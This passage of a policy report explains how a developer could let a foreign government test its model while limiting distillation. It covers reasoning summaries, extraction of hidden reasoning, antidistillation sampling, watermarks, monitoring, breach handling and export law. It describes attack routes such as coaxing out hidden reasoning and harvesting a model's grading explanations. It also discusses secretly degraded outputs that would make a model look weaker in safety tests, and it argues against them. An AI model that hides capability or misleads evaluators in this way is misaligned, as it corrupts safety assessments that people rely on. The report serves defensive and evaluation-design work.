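The developers' own measurements support showing users summaries instead of a model's full reasoning. A student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI also found that exact traces taught coding and defensive security better than summaries did, even after some light reinforcement learning, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning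 trace leaks to block model distillation*.

Reinforcement learning may erase the disadvantage of training a student model on summaries of another model's reasoning instead of the full traces. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) had a weak model expand summaries and answers into approximate reasoning, then trained a student with 3 billion weights on the result. The student initially did worse than one trained on the full traces, but after both went through reinforcement learning, there was essentially no gap between them on hard mathematics problems. The same method worked about as well as full traces with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

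Those experiments used small student models and only mathematics, whereas the developers' results concern coding, which is closer to what governments test. A host can expect summaries to slow a copier on agent tasks, but shouldn't count on them to stop a laboratory that does a lot of reinforcement learning anyway, as every leading one does.

Summaries also don't help if the tester can get the model to repeat its hidden reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made this much harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. The figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so distillers may still be collecting plenty of final answers. O’Shei reported that OpenAI's internal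 attacks recovered protected reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% from GPT-6.2 Astra.

These protections can disrupt a test. New customers can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation with some Claude models, and OpenAI's service drops the model's later reasoning when a customer makes such an edit. Evaluators sometimes edit conversations legitimately, for example to restart a long run from the middle.

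Anthropic's classifier, which blocks attempts to extract reasoning, has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, 许 reported. Because each exchange can trigger a false positive, a rate of exactly 0.1% would interrupt about 5% of agent runs that are 50 exchanges long. The host should mark every blocked exchange so that the tester can repeat the run instead of counting it as a failure.

### Deciding what leaves the room

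The billion tokens from the example suite would take up about four gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Once the tester has the transcripts, the host cannot verify that the tester has deleted every copy. A deletion clause is still worth having because it prevents careless reuse and gives honest staff a clear rule. The clause should also name who may read the files before deletion, and exclude anyone who trains models.

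Evaluators often find out later that a task was broken or that the marking program rejected correct answers, and they can't correct the score if the transcripts have been deleted. The host could keep an archive of the transcripts and give the tester its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files. In a dispute, both sides can open the archive on the host's premises and check that it is the original.

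Supervised sessions avoid the problem of deletion by keeping the transcripts in a room that the host controls. The testers work on the host's computers, read whatever they need, and leave with scores and a few approved excerpts. This works only for small tests. An agent transcript of 49,000 tokens takes about two and a half hours to read in full, so reading 200 would take six people two working weeks, though they could skim much of the text because many of the tokens are program output.

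The testers will also remember what they read. A skilled hacker can easily remember one clever technique, even though nobody can memorise enough text to train a model.

### Making transcripts harder to train on

If some transcripts must leave the room, the host may want to make them less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method, which makes the teacher model favour tokens that would harm a student model trained on them.

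The developer can't know which student a copier will use, so it uses a stand-in with weights θ. It calculates g, the direction in which small changes to those weights make the stand-in worse at a chosen task. For every possible next token, it then computes

Δ = (log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ)) / ε

where ε is a very small number. If Δ is positive, a slightly damaged stand-in would be more likely to write that token, so training a student to write it pushes the student towards the damage. The developer adds λΔ to the teacher's own score for the token, with λ setting the strength.

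In the earlier "Take the tablets with" example, a λΔ of 1.5 for "water" and zero for the other tokens would raise the probability of "water" from 24% to 59% and lower that of "food" from 67% to 36%. The altered sentence would still read naturally, but "water" would replace "food" as the most likely next word.

In one experiment by Savani and colleagues, the teacher's altered traces left students worse than they were before distillation, while the teacher still scored 70%. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on students only after the teacher's own score had fallen to 20%.

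But a copier can repair much of the damage. Javaheri and colleagues tested the method at strengths that cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three harmed the student at first. After reinforcement learning, students trained at the two lower strengths performed almost as well as one trained on normal traces, and better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. The strongest setting did lasting harm, but only because it made the teacher so bad. The researchers considered even a 10% loss too much for a commercial service to accept.

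Other defences change the finished text instead. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, rewritten traces cut students' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, to about 10%, close to random guessing. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the traces and reports that they still harmed students after a program paraphrased them. Neither result shows how much of the harm would remain after the further training that undid antidistillation sampling. *DistillGuard* (2026) compared nine defences that act on a model's outputs and found that most gave limited protection against even the simplest copier.

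A watermark helps the host prove afterwards that someone trained a model on its transcripts. One common kind uses a secret key to select about half the vocabulary at each step and slightly raises the scores of the selected tokens. A model trained on the text picks up a preference for the same tokens, too faint for a reader to notice but detectable statistically. If the model chooses them 51,000 times out of 100,000, when 50,000 would be expected by chance, the excess is more than six standard errors.

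In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in experiments that a watermark in one model's output can be detected in a second model trained on that output. With access to the second model's weights, they could detect the watermark with a false-alarm chance below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5% of the training text carried it.

The example suite is near that limit. Its billion tokens would make up about 5% of a 20-billion-token fine-tuning set, but a copier who kept only the most useful 70 to 130 million would reduce the share to below 1%. Rephrasing the text can also weaken a watermark. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, which would make the check easier for an American host than for a Chinese host examining a closed American model.

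*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) points out that watermarks don't prevent distillation and that most change the model's output probabilities. The change can be small enough to be acceptable in a test, but the host should disclose it and let the tester compare scores with the watermark on and off.

### Why secret changes would ruin the test

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American companies subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers. If a company did this to a government tester, the model would seem weaker than it is. A model that could break into a power company's network might fail to do so in the test, and the tester would report that it was safe.

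The damage occurs even if the host alters nothing, because the advisory is public and any Chinese tester can read it. If the model performs a dangerous task, the tester can still believe the result, because altering the outputs is unlikely to have given it that ability. But if the model fails, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the ability or the host altered its outputs, so the failure can't reassure anyone.

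A company is more likely to cause false test results by accident than on purpose. It may use an automatic system that alters the model's responses to suspicious traffic, and an honest evaluation looks suspicious. Unless the company exempts the test account, the testers could receive altered responses. Models trained to answer high-risk users more cautiously pose the same risk.

Anthropic has already had to reverse a similar policy. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 disclosed that the model would become less effective at requests about developing leading language models, and that users would not be told when this happened. After an outcry, the company apologised and made the limit visible (Willison, 2026). Flagged requests now go openly to an older model. Anthropic said it chose invisible safeguards because users can probe visible ones for weaknesses, so visible safeguards take longer to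 get right.

Altering a model's output secretly has a real advantage when a company faces thousands of anonymous accounts. Secrecy matters much less with one named tester who has a fixed allowance, because the host can refuse a request or stop the test. The host therefore loses little by giving up secret alterations. It can still acceptably rewrite the reasoning traces if it does so openly, so that the tester knows to ignore them, and leaves the final answers and the agent's commands unchanged.

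Testers need a way to check a host's promise not to alter the model's outputs. If the model is on general sale, they can buy ordinary access under another name and ask both versions the same 1,000 questions. The agreement should permit this, since a hidden account would otherwise break the company's rules. If the public version scores 70% and the host has weakened the test version by a tenth, to 63%, the difference is 3.3 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. The comparison would miss weakening limited to a few dangerous abilities.

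If a model is unreleased, the tester has no public version to compare it with. The tester can repeat the ordinary questions after the release. This check comes too late to influence the decision, but it gives the host a reason to be honest. Checks based on how the text looks are unlikely to help, because researchers are working to defeat them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) concentrates its changes in a few influential parts of a reasoning trace to make them hard to detect. The Chinese companies reportedly run quality checks to catch altered outputs, but a government tester may not have such checks.

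### Monitoring a tester

One early detection system, PRADA, raised an alarm when the pattern of a customer's successive queries differed from ordinary use. An honest evaluation would set off the same alarm, so the host should instead compare the test with the agreed plan, which lists the tasks, number of runs and dates.

| Sign of possible misuse | Innocent explanation | What would help to settle it |
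|---|---|---|
| The same prompt many times | Measuring how often the model succeeds | Whether the repeats match the agreed number of runs |
| Heavy use in one subject | The suite tests one dangerous ability | The agreed task list |
| Maximum use from the first day | The testing window is short | The agreed dates |
| Questions outside the list | Following up on a surprising result | Whether they relate to a run that just finished |
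| Asking the model to grade other answers and explain the grades | Automatic marking of open-ended tasks | Whether the tester accepts another model as grader |
| Asking for the reasoning behind a finished answer | Checking for a lucky guess | Whether reading the trace on site would do |
| Editing the model's earlier messages | Restarting a long run from the middle | The log of the original run |
| Asking the model to continue a text word for word | Checking whether it trained on the test questions | Whose text it is |

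Requests for the model to grade answers and explain its grades deserve more attention than repeated queries do. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how a copier can collect a model's reasoning by asking it to explain how it judges other answers. Evaluators also routinely use models as graders, but an honest tester loses little by grading with a published model on its own computers. A tester who insists on full explanations from the host's model should have to say why.

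A tester who can't follow up on an odd answer may misread it, so the host might set aside 5% of the runs for unplanned questions and log them separately. The limit also caps what the tester could collect by disguising training prompts as follow-ups.

Monitoring also gives the host a record of the tester's questions. A tester may reasonably ask that only a few named staff read the logs and that the host not train its model on the questions, because such training would invalidate the next test.

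### What happens after a breach

Most apparent breaches will probably be mistakes, such as a script that runs twice. The host should pause the test, show the tester the log and allow a few days for an explanation. The host can then deduct any queries outside the plan from the tester's allowance, or end access if the tester extracted hidden reasoning or passed transcripts to a developer.

Ending access doesn't recover what the tester has already extracted, so the terms matter most before a breach, when the host can release the tester's allowance of runs in stages. If the tester gets 1,000 runs at a time and the host reviews each batch before releasing the next, a breach exposes at most one batch. The reviews add delay, which makes this harder for a test with a tight deadline.

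The host should never punish a suspected breach by secretly lowering the quality of the answers, for the reasons above. The terms should also penalize the host's own breaches. If the host supplies the wrong version of the model or alters its outputs, the tester should be able to repeat the affected runs and say publicly that it had to.

Testers may also discover weaknesses in the safeguards, or flaws in real software, and a rival might prefer to keep them secret. AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators, requires them to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find, according to Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. An agreement between governments could copy that requirement and set a deadline, such as seven days. The host can enforce disclosure only where it has its own logs of what the model found.

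### Whether export rules would restrict the access

American export rules cover technology as well as goods. Showing controlled technology to a foreign visitor counts as an export to the visitor's country, so the rules apply even if the session is held in the United States.

Answering a query doesn't transfer the model's weights or code, and much of an ordinary answer is already published information, which export controls generally don't cover. A model with its safeguards off is more of a problem, because a successful test might produce controlled technology, such as technology for producing certain pathogens or for developing software that breaks into computers. The host should assume that it needs a licence, or at least a written ruling from the Commerce Department.

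An agreement with China's whole AI safety network could cause legal trouble that an agreement with CAICT alone might avoid. The US Commerce Department put BAAI, a member of the network, on its Entity List in March 2025, two months after adding Zhipu. American exporters need a licence to give listed organisations anything that export controls cover.

The US government can also intervene in particular cases, as it did in June 2026 when it restricted Anthropic's newest hosted models. The refusal to sell to China, however, is partly company policy. Anthropic says it refuses for national security reasons, and it could presumably make an exception if the government asked.

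China requires licences to export technologies listed in an official catalogue, which has included some AI techniques since 2020. Its Data Security Law also restricts sending "important data" abroad. Answering American queries from servers in China probably doesn't count as exporting the model's technology, but putting a copy of the model on a server abroad for the testers might. Both governments change such rules often, so each side should get a written ruling before the first query.

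### Two example schedules

Both schedules start from a request for 2,000 tasks with ten runs each. One is for a model on general sale, and the other is for an unreleased model with its safeguards off. The numbers are illustrative and should be adjusted to the question.

| Term | Released model | Unreleased safeguards-off model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do both governments' tests give the same results? | Can the model carry out serious cyberattacks? |
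| Tasks and runs | 2,000 tasks, 10 runs each: 20,000 runs | 300 hacking tasks, 4 runs each, then 30 more runs on up to 60 unsolved tasks: 3,000 runs |
| New tokens | About 1 billion | About 147 million |
| Tokens processed, with rereading | About 25 billion | About 3.7 billion |
| Version | The one customers use | Misuse filters off, ordinary weights |
| Reasoning | The summaries customers get | Full traces, read on site |
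| Logprobs, logit bias and fine-tuning | None | None, unless the developer runs the fine-tuning |
| Setting | The tester's own offices | The host's premises, on a network cut off from the internet |
| What leaves | All transcripts | Scores for each task, and 30 excerpts of up to 1,000 tokens |
| Archive | The tester deletes its copy after a year | The host keeps it, and the tester takes the hash |
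| Altered outputs | None | None |

The released-model schedule keeps all 20,000 runs because a rival could buy most of what cutting them would protect. By the earlier estimate, 1,350 to 2,700 transcripts useful to a commercial laboratory would remain. If American companies become much better at shutting out disguised customers, the host should cut the schedule to two runs per task, which would reduce the evaluation's precision very little.

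Under the other schedule, at most 30,000 tokens of text leave the room, or 0.02% of what the model writes. That practically rules out distillation from the transcripts. The rival still learns how capable the unreleased model is, which may be the most valuable fact in the test, and its specialists may remember new attack techniques. If the model exploits an unknown flaw in real software, the host should withhold that transcript until someone has fixed the flaw, although a tester who saw the exploit could still remember it.

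This protection has several drawbacks for the evaluation. With 300 tasks, the standard error of the average score rises to about 2.4 points. The testers cannot take the transcripts home to study, and they must reveal their hacking tasks to a foreign company. They also have no public version to compare with, so they must largely trust the host's promise that it has altered nothing.

For each of the 60 hardest tasks, 34 failures in 34 runs would rule out a success rate above about 8%. To rule out anything above 1%, the governments would need 299 runs per task, or 17,940 for those tasks alone, nearly as many as in the whole original request. The host could agree to that more easily than it seems, because the extra transcripts would never leave its building. The extra runs would mainly require more computing time and a longer stay for the testers.
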